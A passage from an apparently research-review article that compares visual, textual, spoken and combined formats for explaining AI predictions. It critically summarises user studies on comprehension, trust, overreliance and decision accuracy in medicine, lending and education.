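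Text can convey the same information as a picture when the explanation is a short list of features, but hardly when it is a heatmap. Even a coarse seven-by-seven heatmap contains 49 scores and their positions. A text listing them all would be unreadable, and a short one such as "the model relied on the lower left lung" omits most of them.

Two pictures can differ in content too. Collaris, Liang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that waterfall plots, unlike ordinary bar charts, let readers see that the scores add up to the prediction, because each bar starts where the last one ended.

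### Charts and text for a cancer risk

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, compared a chart and a text with the same content. They used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and a simple attribution method called Occlusion-1. The method changes one feature to the value of a healthy "baseline" patient, leaves everything else alone and records how far the risk moves:

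$$e_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ at its baseline value}).$$

One fictional patient had a 31.9% risk of stomach or esophageal cancer. The next table lists this patient's scores and the risk each one implies.

| Feature | Patient | Baseline | Score (percentage points) | Risk at the baseline value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | yes | no | 30.8 | 1.1% |
| Age | 65 | 40 | 28.7 | 3.2% |
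| Indigestion | yes | no | 22.1 | 9.8% |
| Smoking | heavy | none | 17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | yes | no | 11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index | 30.6 | 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

The chart showed these scores as bars, and the text gave each one in a line, such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)". A third display was a chart of SHAP scores, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features' values. SHAP had no text version because Rago and colleagues could not find a wording that was both readable and true to the method, so only the two Occlusion-1 displays allow a fair comparison of formats.

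The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone judged two patients with the SHAP chart and two with Occlusion-1, which half of them saw as a chart and half as text. They rated their understanding and their trust from 0 to 10. These are the average ratings for Occlusion-1:

| Rating | Public, chart | Public, text | Students, chart | Students, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
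| Understanding | 5.49 | 6.55 | 6.81 | 6.73 |
| Trust | 5.06 | 5.41 | 6.03 | 5.66 |

Only the difference in the public's ratings of understanding was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and one such result in four comparisons could be due to chance. Rago and colleagues still conclude that format often matters more than content. They reason that people rated the Occlusion-1 text, but not the Occlusion-1 chart, as significantly easier to understand than the SHAP chart. Among the medical students, however, the Occlusion-1 chart and text scored almost the same, so the students' results are no evidence that the text format helped.

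Ratings of understanding also don't show whether people understood an explanation, so Rago and colleagues tested this by asking what a percentage in the explanation meant and offering four definitions. Typical success rates, converted from the published odds, were about 32% for the public and 24% for students with SHAP, and 24% and 39% with Occlusion-1. Guessing would give 25%. Most people could still name the feature with the largest score, so they could read the display without knowing what its numbers meant.

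One of the wrong definitions was that a percentage is the feature's share of the predicted risk. The patient's scores can't be shares, because they add up to 108 points and the whole risk is 31.9%, though it is natural to read them that way. Several features each account for most of the risk because the danger comes from their combination.

Every line of the text states the comparison with the baseline, so the text might have helped people avoid this mistake. But Rago and colleagues merged the chart and text groups for this question, which was their only objective test of comprehension, so the published analysis can't show whether format affected the answers.

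### Picking out the features that mattered

Another online experiment, with 280 people, did test comprehension by format. Participants predicted either a person's risk of obesity or a defendant's risk of reoffending, then saw an AI's prediction and its explanation. The explanation was a set of feature scores, a rule or a counterfactual (a statement of what would have to be different for the prediction to change). Some people saw it as a graphic and others as text, with 20 people in each group. Participants had to tick the features the AI had used.

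The researchers scored the answers on precision, the share of ticked features that were in the explanation, and recall, the share of the explanation's features that people ticked. If an explanation contains three features and someone ticks four, including two of the three, precision is 50% and recall is 67%.

Format made no difference to precision. It affected recall only in the obesity task, where text worked better for feature scores and rules, and graphics worked better for counterfactuals. The kind of explanation mattered far more. In the obesity task, median precision was about 90% with rules but 30% with counterfactuals, which was no better than with no explanation. The 30% figure may slightly understate how well counterfactuals worked, because they include only the features that would have to change, and people who ticked others may have reasonably assumed that the AI used those too.

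Graphics made people more confident in the obesity task. When the AI had contradicted someone's first prediction, confidence rose more after a graphic than after text. So for feature scores and rules, text helped people find the right features, but graphics raised their confidence. People's ratings of how well they understood the model did not correlate with precision or recall. This is weak evidence for text, because the results appeared in only one of two tasks and each kind of explanation had only one graphic design, but it is good evidence against using ratings to choose between formats.

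### Trust and satisfaction with matched content

Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026), in *Visual or Textual*, took particular care to match the content of their visual and textual explanations. They studied a system that recommends videos and articles to students based on concepts the students say they haven't understood. The visual explanations used coloured keywords, colour bands, bar charts and a word cloud to show how closely an item matched each concept. The textual explanations gave the same similarity scores in fixed sentence templates. All 54 participants tried both versions while thinking aloud in an online session.

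| Rating | Text | Visual | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.98 | no |
| Transparency (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.94 | no |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 5.64 | yes |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.21 | yes |

When asked directly, 46 people preferred the visual version and 6 preferred the text. Answers about trust were more mixed. The visual version gave 23 more trust, the text gave 11 more, and 18 saw no difference. One of the 18 said that trust depends on how accurate the results are, not on how quickly an explanation can be understood.

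The two versions contained the same information, but the visual version showed its colour bands from the start, while readers of the text version had to click a button to see an item's similarity scores. Several participants said they liked the visual version partly because it required no clicking. A text version that showed its scores immediately might have narrowed the gap.

Ain and colleagues also write that the visual version produced more "appropriate trust", meaning that people follow good recommendations and reject bad ones. Their experiment can't show this, because they measured trust with a questionnaire and never checked whether people rejected bad recommendations.

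Other experiments have found that people trust text more. Rago and colleagues cite a 2023 study of automated financial advice by Bertrand and others, in which text increased trust compared with charts. According to Ain and colleagues, a 2019 study by Kouki and others found text more persuasive than pictures. These studies used very different kinds of pictures, so there may be no general ranking of pictures and text for trust.

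Trust can also vary between types of picture. In 2020, Yang and colleagues tested explanations that show a person similar examples, drawn as images or charts and arranged in a grid, tree or graph. The layout affected how much people trusted the classifier. If people in a study trust "visual" explanations more, the particular arrangement used may therefore be the reason.

### Heatmaps and text on chest X-rays

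Unlike the experiments so far, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when the AI is wrong and a mistake would matter. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had training in reading X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 chest X-rays. For every image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

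Each person saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a short text and 20 with both. A model trained on real radiology reports generated the texts, which described features such as the location, size and severity of its findings. Averaged over all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with text alone than with heatmaps alone, and 7.3 points lower than with both together. Compared with those who saw both, people who saw only text missed about one more error for every 14 wrong suggestions.

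#### When text misled people

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can be mostly correct even when the AI's suggestion is wrong, as when a text accurately describes a shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. Text did the most harm in such cases, making people 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than they were with no explanation. The accurate details seem to have made the false conclusion more convincing.

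In the reverse case, where the suggestion was right but the explanation contained many errors, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with heatmaps. Unlike bad heatmaps, bad texts usually didn't make people doubt good advice. Overall, people agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% on average in the other conditions. Similarly, in the experiment on highlighted chatbot answers, highlights made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

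People gave text, the format that misled them, the best average rank (1.85 out of 4), followed by the combination (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heatmaps (3.11). They also thought the AI with heatmaps was about 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both gave suggestions from the same classifier. People needed 36.0 seconds per image without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

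#### What the combination added

Kayser and colleagues call the combination of heatmaps and text the most useful explanation. Their evidence comes from images where right suggestions had good explanations and wrong suggestions had poor ones. On those images, accuracy was 7.1 points higher with both formats than with text alone, and 4.5 points higher than with heatmaps alone. A heatmap that highlights the wrong part of the chest might alert a doctor who would otherwise believe the text.

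But a doctor can't know beforehand whether the quality of an explanation matches that of the suggestion. On images where the two didn't match, with good explanations for wrong suggestions or poor ones for right suggestions, the combination reduced accuracy by 3.9 points compared with no explanation (p = 0.06). The gains and losses largely cancelled out, so there was no overall benefit. Whether the combination helps in a hospital would depend on how often the explanations there are good when the suggestions are good.

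The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of format, because a text can name a symptom, give its severity and sound certain, while a heatmap only shows a location. Kayser and colleagues suspect that people trusted the texts because of their assertive or human-sounding tone. A simple test would be to add a text that only names the region the heatmap highlights. If people were as critical of that text as of the heatmap, the extra content or tone of the original texts would explain the difference, rather than the use of words.

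### Adding words to a picture or a picture to words

Szymanski, Conati and colleagues (2023), in *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, studied what people gain from adding a second explanation format to the one they already have. They built an app that recommends an exercise or a lesson after people describe a recent episode of chronic pain and how they reacted to it. The visual explanation listed the themes the app had found in the person's answers and highlighted the most important ones. The text explanation gave a main theme and the reasoning, for example that negative emotions increase the perception of pain and mindfulness can reduce those emotions.

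Of the 262 participants, 143 first used the app with text alone and 119 with the picture alone. Everyone then used it with both. Most preferred the combination, including 83.7% of those who started with the picture and 73.7% of those who started with text. This may be because, according to their comments, people found the picture quick to scan but short on detail, and some mistook it for a summary of their own answers rather than an explanation. Those who started with text more often said that the picture made the explanation more attractive.

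This preference is partly for more information, because the text contained medical reasoning that the picture lacked. People also always saw the combination second, when they already knew the app. The experiment therefore supports giving lay people the reasons behind advice, but not necessarily giving them two formats.

It is unclear whether combining pictures and words improved people's ratings of the explanations. Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2023 that it raised perceived usefulness but did not significantly change trust, transparency, persuasiveness or satisfaction. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), a journal article on what appears to be the same experiment, reports significant gains in all five.

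The 2023 paper also contains figures that fit neither version. It gives the average change in each rating, on a 0-to-100 scale, separately for people above and below the median on one personality trait. The average usefulness rating rose by 1.6 points in one group and fell by 3.9 in the other. If the groups were about equal in size, all five ratings fell slightly on average, although these figures leave out people exactly at the median. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the stated preference is the firmer result. Neither paper reports a test of whether people understood the explanations.

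### Expertise and personality

The best format may depend on the reader's knowledge. Ain and colleagues and Rago and colleagues both describe a 2021 experiment by Szymanski and others in which lay people preferred visual explanations but often misinterpreted them, and understood textual ones better.

The cancer-risk ratings are consistent with this, since the public rated the text as clearer than the chart and the medical students did not. But the difference between the two groups is only about 1.8 standard errors, which is too small to rule out chance. And, as Rago and colleagues acknowledge, medical students are not experienced doctors.

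People who know a subject don't necessarily know about AI or how to read charts. Kayser and colleagues chose participants who could read X-rays but might still want help, and they cite a 2023 study by Gaube and others in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of doctors who weren't specialists in the task. A radiologist might spot a misleading text more easily, or might have no use for any of the explanations. Participants using the pain app needed no medical knowledge, but many wanted the explanation to provide some. Because each of these groups lacks something different, "experts prefer charts" would be too simple a rule even if the evidence supported it.

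#### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. Szymanski and colleagues found that when the second format appeared, trust fell by 4.0 points on the 100-point scale among people who scored high on this trait and rose by 1.9 among low scorers. Transparency and usefulness followed the same pattern. Most high scorers still said they preferred the combination of formats.

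The effect is small and may not be real. The p-values for the three ratings were between 0.02 and 0.04, and none would remain significant after correcting for the five ratings tested. Ain and colleagues measured the same trait and found no sign that it affected how people rated pictures and text, though they didn't test a combination of the two.

#### Personality and decision style

Ain and colleagues examined ten personal characteristics. More conscientious people gained more trust and satisfaction from the visual version, and more agreeable people felt more in control with it. People who decide intuitively trusted both versions about equally, while less intuitive people trusted the visual one more. The last result is surprising, because people can read a chart at a glance, which seems to suit intuitive readers. The hypothesis in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based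 explanations for recommendations* (2021) was that intuitive people would prefer bar charts to text.

With ten characteristics and four ratings, Ain and colleagues had 40 chances to find an effect. They found four, when about two would be expected by chance. They report that the results held after a correction for multiple tests, but all four were only just significant and wouldn't remain significant after a correction across all 40.

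Familiarity with charts and technical expertise had no detectable effect in this study, although they seem the most likely traits to matter. The visual version may have been simple enough for everyone, or the sample, recruited largely through universities, may have included few people who struggle with charts. These results do not give designers a reason to match formats to personality. A button for switching between picture and text, like the one in the system that Ain and colleagues tested, would let readers choose a format without anyone having to measure their personalities.

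### Speech, touch and conversation

People who can't see a heatmap can't use it, even if its colours suit people with colour vision deficiency. Trees and rules are easier to adapt to speech. For the loan applicant with the guarantor, a spoken explanation could be "no missed payments, income under 40,000, has a guarantor, so approve", which covers the whole path through the tree. Reading out the full table would take four rules with up to four entries each, and the listener couldn't glance back at an earlier row. Cognitive load theory therefore predicts that speech will work well for a single decision and badly for comparing rules.

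There is little evidence to test this prediction. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), 140 older adults judged explanations from Robin, a voice assistant that reminded people of routine tasks and warned them of emergencies. The experiment compared four versions of Robin, each with a different personality and judged by 35 people. The versions cited the same facts in different words, so the experiment tested wording carefully, but it did not compare speech with pictures. Participants also saw Robin's help in illustrated storyboards, which a blind person could not have used.

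Researchers have studied conversation more, mostly as an addition to charts. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes an experiment on a conversational guide that answers questions about explanation charts and tries to correct conclusions that the charts don't support. The 316 participants, most of whom knew little about AI, saw the charts alone, with a notice about their scope, or with the guide. The notice is a useful control because it helps separate the effect of conversation from that of extra information. All participants had to use a desktop computer to inspect the charts, so the guide was not a substitute for seeing them.

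*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) also tested a language model's explanations of charts, on 128 people. It measured how well people felt they understood the charts and how much they trusted them. Only 75 participants passed all three attention and honesty checks, and 59% said they used explainable-AI tools every week, which is unlikely to be true of most people who receive an explanation.

Rago and colleagues mention a study by Schmude and others in which people understood and liked plain text less than explanations they could discuss or interact with. Being able to ask questions could matter even more to listeners, since they would not have to sit through a long description to reach the part they need.

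A heatmap poses a harder problem, because its main advantage is showing where the important parts are. A spoken description could name the regions with the highest scores, but it would lose their shapes and borders, and someone would have to decide which regions to name. A raised surface might preserve the shapes for people who read by touch. Researchers could compare the two by giving blind participants the same scores in both forms and testing how accurately they interpret them.

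## Reviews, interviews and studies of people deciding with AI help

Designers try to make explanations easy to read, hoping that readers will make better decisions. For example, a doctor who reads a heatmap correctly might notice that an AI has relied on the wrong part of an X-ray, and overrule it. Researchers have tested this idea far more often for heatmaps than for decision trees, and their results vary widely.

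### When heatmaps help

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications. Every study explained a real image classifier with heatmaps or similar highlighting and measured how well people performed a task. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without explanations, 26 found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect.

Those counts overlap because one study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They also give a tiny effect as much weight as a large one. Müller set no minimum quality standard, and only about half of the 68 studies reported significance tests. The counts therefore show that results are mixed, but not how likely a new heatmap is to help.

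Much of the variation comes from the task. Some tasks are about the AI, such as predicting its answer, and others are about the image, such as naming the bird in it.

| Task | What Müller found |
|---|---|
| Noticing that the AI relies on something it shouldn't | Heatmaps helped more consistently than in any other task about the AI |
| Learning how the AI tells two similar kinds of leaf apart | Heatmaps helped in both studies |
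| Working out why the AI confuses two similar species | No help, and harm in one study |
| Classifying everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classifying difficult images, such as bird species or medical scans | Usually no benefit |
| Learning to classify, with heatmaps as feedback during training | People did better in a later test without them |

Heatmaps help when a person needs to know which part of the input a model relied on. They make it obvious when a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, because the colours fall on the water. They are less help when it confuses two kinds of fox, because the colours fall on the fox whichever kind it picks. In a study of experienced chess players, one kind of map helped them choose moves, but two others made them worse at it by highlighting too few or too many positions.

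In tasks about the AI, heatmaps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, whereas in tasks about the image they helped only when the AI was right. This difference matters in medicine, where a 2019 study by Sayres and others found that heatmaps improved doctors' diagnoses when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

The review may underestimate heatmaps for an important use, helping people find a target. Older research on visual inspection found that correct highlighting helps with this, but Müller had to exclude the heatmap studies of such tasks because they compared people who had both an AI and heatmaps with people who had neither.

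### How much the display explains

Only two of the 68 studies varied how a heatmap was drawn. In one, by Famiglini and others (2024), radiologists looked for bone fractures. The more expert radiologists were more accurate with finely detailed maps than with maps that marked broad areas. The less expert did better with ordinary heatmap colours than with a scheme in which red or blue showed whether the AI had found a fracture. Neither group benefited from both changes. In the other study, people did equally well whether a heatmap or blurring marked the important areas.

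Müller concludes from two studies that the effect of visualisation seems small. Two studies are limited evidence, but experiments with deliberately bad heatmaps support the same conclusion. When people estimated ages from photographs of faces, they were as accurate with distorted heatmaps as with normal ones. If distorting a heatmap doesn't make people less accurate, they are probably getting little from it, and better colours could hardly improve their answers.

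Changing the attribution method made a difference more often. Of the 38 studies that used several versions of a heatmap, 18 found that people's performance depended on the version. But most of those versions came from different methods, so they differed in content as well as appearance. In every study that added an indication of *what* the AI had recognised in the highlighted area, such as similar examples from its data, people did better than with ordinary heatmaps.

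### Spotting a classifier's mistakes

Two experiments from 2021 did much to lower expectations. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 people. Two were heatmaps, and the other two explained a prediction by matching parts of the photograph to small patches from the training images.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the right one. The researchers removed the class names so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants picked correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

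The explanations thus contained some useful information, but not enough to rely on. Participants still wanted them, and said they would give up a model with explanations only if the alternative was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

One of the four models was a decision tree with 511 tests, each checking whether a certain patch appeared in the photograph. Classifying a bird took at most ten of these tests, but the full tree overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Kim and colleagues therefore showed participants the model's path up to the last two decisions and asked them to make only those two. Before this, they taught all participants how a small tree works. The results for this model come from people who had been trained and who read only part of the tree.

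*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to how the experiment treated the two patch-matching models. It argues that people's ratings of vague qualities on fine scales are unreliable, and that the experiment hid the match scores these models use to predict. The objection doesn't affect the heatmap results.

In the second 2021 experiment, by Nguyen and others, people judged whether photographs matched a label. According to Müller, heatmaps didn't help with everyday objects and had no overall effect with dog breeds. They made people less accurate with dog photographs altered to fool the classifier. AI experts gained no more from the heatmaps than laypeople did. The heatmaps were also no more useful than maps of the parts of a photograph that stand out to the eye, which are made without a classifier.

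### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have mostly confirmed that heatmaps add little to the AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation by showing the answer first. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then either a heatmap or a written explanation, and could change their own answer after each.

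| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but did not raise their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence without improving accuracy. These results combine heatmap and text explanations. A second experiment split 100 people into five groups of 20. One group had no AI, and the others saw the AI's answer alone, with a heatmap, with text, or with the probability the AI gave each option. Accuracy was 24.6% without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the other four groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. The AI was right on six puzzles in ten, so people would have scored 60% by accepting all its answers. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from heatmaps.

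Text explanations did help in a third experiment, where 80 people answered questions from a law-school admission test. Accuracy was 72.5% with explanations written by a language model and 48.5% with the AI's answer alone. It was only 55.5% with explanations written by human experts, so the advantage can't come simply from using words. Text may help because people can check a written argument line by line against the question, whereas a heatmap over a puzzle shows only which panels mattered to the network.

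Even the best group corrected only 47.5% of the AI's mistakes. It's also unclear how reliable the difference in corrections is, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts who already had another kind of explanation were 81.7% accurate with heatmaps added and 75% accurate without them. The paper concludes that heatmaps aid decisions, but a one-tailed test gave a p-value of 0.09, so the difference could easily be chance.

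#### Rules, feature scores and examples

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, tested explanations of tabular data by having 288 people approve or refuse eight loan applications. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Each of the other four groups saw the prediction with either feature scores, a rule, three similar applications, or three counterfactuals (altered applications).

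None of these explanations significantly improved accuracy in the planned test. The AI's confidence score did change people's behaviour, as the odds that they would agree with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when the score was high.

Later, unplanned analyses suggested that counterfactuals might help, although people rated them harder to understand than feature scores. According to the summary of these analyses, counterfactuals made people agree more with correct predictions but decide less accurately on them, which is impossible with only two options. The figures make sense if wrong predictions were the baseline for comparison. In that case, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a right decision when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right.

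The similar applications looked almost identical on screen to the counterfactuals but had no measurable effect. The benefit of the counterfactuals, if it is real, therefore doesn't come from the layout.

### How long people look at an explanation

In most experiments on how explanations are displayed, people have to study the explanation to answer the questions, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare formats in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and found that many participants had barely looked at the explanations.

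The 283 people in the analysis predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they read a table of facts such as grades and tuition debts, made an initial prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw how much each fact mattered to the AI, shown as red and green highlighting in the table, as a bar chart or as text.

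People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. In one explanation, the researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those tested missed it. The researchers admit that they hid it too well. The instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on.

Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, though the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Quick final decisions were no less accurate than slow ones, so participants weren't simply careless. They spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

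The format affected how long people took and how often they changed their minds. The next table compares each format with having no explanation. The odds of switching cover only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first choice.

| Format | Time for the final choice | Odds of switching to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times as long | 1.5 times (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times as long | 4.9 times |
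| Text | 4.0 times as long | 6.5 times |

The change in odds looks larger than the difference in how often people switched. If a third of people switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises the share to about three-quarters. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 22 for text.

The formats are also harder to compare because they were tested in two different rounds. In the first, which included the groups with highlighting or no explanation, the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions and worked out scores to fit them. The second round tested bar charts and text with a real model. Bar charts and text are the only formats that can be compared without this difference.

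More time and more switching did not clearly lead to better judgement. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Among people with experience of AI, those who saw bar charts switched more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). Spillner and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, but they resemble the finding that text explanations made doctors more likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestions.

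#### What this means for results from attentive readers

Even with feature alignment, people needed about 20 seconds to find a prediction in a rule set, so someone who gives the explanation five seconds won't finish. Time savings of this kind, measured in a laboratory, apply to people with a reason to read, such as an auditor checking a set of rules or an applicant contesting a refusal.

For everyone else, the most important part of a display is what they see at a glance, perhaps the longest bar or the brightest patch. Small labels, legends and notes about limits are easy to miss, so relying on a legend to correct a misleading colour scale is risky.

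More people might also read a display if it takes less time, but Spillner and colleagues' results can't show this because highlighting, the fastest of the three formats, was part of a table that people had already read.

A tool could give a brief explanation when the AI agrees with the user and a fuller one when it disagrees, since people look longer when there is disagreement. However, the tool would then help least when the user and the AI make the same mistake.

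### Reading in what an explanation doesn't state

People who read an explanation may draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations were for models that predicted disease risk from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI).

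Each participant saw four explanations and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the two statements could be checked against the explanation, so the right answer for the other was always "cannot infer". For example, a bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model overall. Participants could use it to check whether glucose was the most important, but not whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk.

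| Explanation | Right about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% |
| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual in words | 53% |
| The model itself, as a tree or an equation | 50% |

People did much worse when asked about what the explanations left out. They did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% correctly answered that they couldn't tell. For the bar chart and the model itself, people who got this question wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

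Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that easily understood explanations are also the most misleading. The map and the bar chart were the easiest to understand, and people over-interpreted them more than counterfactuals. But people over-interpreted the model itself about as much, although it was the hardest to understand. The four explanations differed in both content and form, so the experiment can't show whether drawing them differently would have prevented the mistakes.

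People in the study made two mistakes that designers can anticipate. They tended to assume that the two measurements shown on the map were the most important ones, though the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used. With trees, they tended to assume that the test at the root was the most important. In the loan tree, the root test is about missed payments. If only five applicants in a hundred had missed one, that test would settle five decisions and the income test would settle most of the rest. An ordinary tree diagram would look the same whatever these numbers were, but an icicle plot would show the difference in the widths of its bars.

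### What people say about trees in interviews

For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. The interviews took place in 2019 and lasted just over an hour on average. Participants imagined using an AI to price a house, assess their risk of diabetes, judge a self-driving car or learn to identify birds. They looked at cards showing twelve kinds of information about the AI, chose the most useful ones and explained their choices.

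Several people liked the decision tree because it showed how the AI reached its answer, but a number found it confusing or too full of information, even though it had only two features and two layers. One participant thought it looked "more like a program in process" and suggested hiding it behind an icon instead of putting it on the first screen. Another understood the tree but wouldn't use it to explain a house price to family.

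All the complaints about confusion that Jin and colleagues quote come from the bird task, while people pricing a house said they used the tree to find their own case or see what they could change. A tree may suit a table of facts better than a photograph, because people can look at the bird's beak for themselves. This is a guess, since the quotations are only a selection.

Many participants ignored most of the tree and looked for the path that applied to them. One asked for a mark showing where their own house fell in the tree. This fits timed experiments in which, for classifying a single case, the size of the tree mattered less than how far down it the reader had to go to answer the question. Highlighting the path would save readers from working it out, while leaving the other branches visible for anyone who wants to know what would change the result.

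The interviews also revealed misunderstandings that a test of speed would miss. Some people thought the rules were instructions humans had given the AI. Others treated importance scores as advice. One participant saw that body weight scored higher than exercise and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym, although the scores didn't show what would lower the risk of diabetes.

#### What interviews can establish

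These interviews can't show how common such problems are, particularly since the 32 participants had answered advertisements in places such as libraries and community centres. The cards contained invented content, nobody had to reach a correct answer, and the interviewer explained anything that people didn't understand. The tree might have confused more people without this help.

A display that people find difficult at first may also become the better one with practice. Jin and colleagues dropped a card that showed rules as a table after their first five interviews because participants found it hard to interpret. But tables did best in the experiment with business students, who had time to work through problems with them, whereas the interviewees were giving a first impression. A designer might therefore introduce a table carefully rather than avoid it.

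### Tools in everyday use

Of the 68 studies on heatmaps and performance that Müller reviewed, 65 were experiments, two were interview studies and one examined a sample of work.

Balayn and others (2022) and Sun and others (2023) interviewed professional AI developers, who used heatmaps to form and test ideas about which features a model relied on and to find its vulnerabilities. But some stopped after finding one apparent fault in a few images, without checking whether it affected the rest of the data. These reports are useful because the developers know the tools, but developers have more time than a doctor who must decide about a patient, and a different purpose.

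Only six of the 68 studies used medical images. The most useful evidence for a hospital would come from a working image viewer in which doctors can turn the heatmap on and off. The viewer could record how often they use it, how long they look at it and whether they then change their diagnosis.

Simply comparing scans read with and without the heatmap would be misleading, however. Doctors would probably turn it on for the difficult scans, where they make more mistakes anyway, so a helpful heatmap could appear to do harm. The viewer could avoid this by showing the heatmap from the start on a random selection of scans and leaving it off on the others. It could also randomly vary the colour scale or the clamping limits, and the hospital could compare the diagnoses with later test results.
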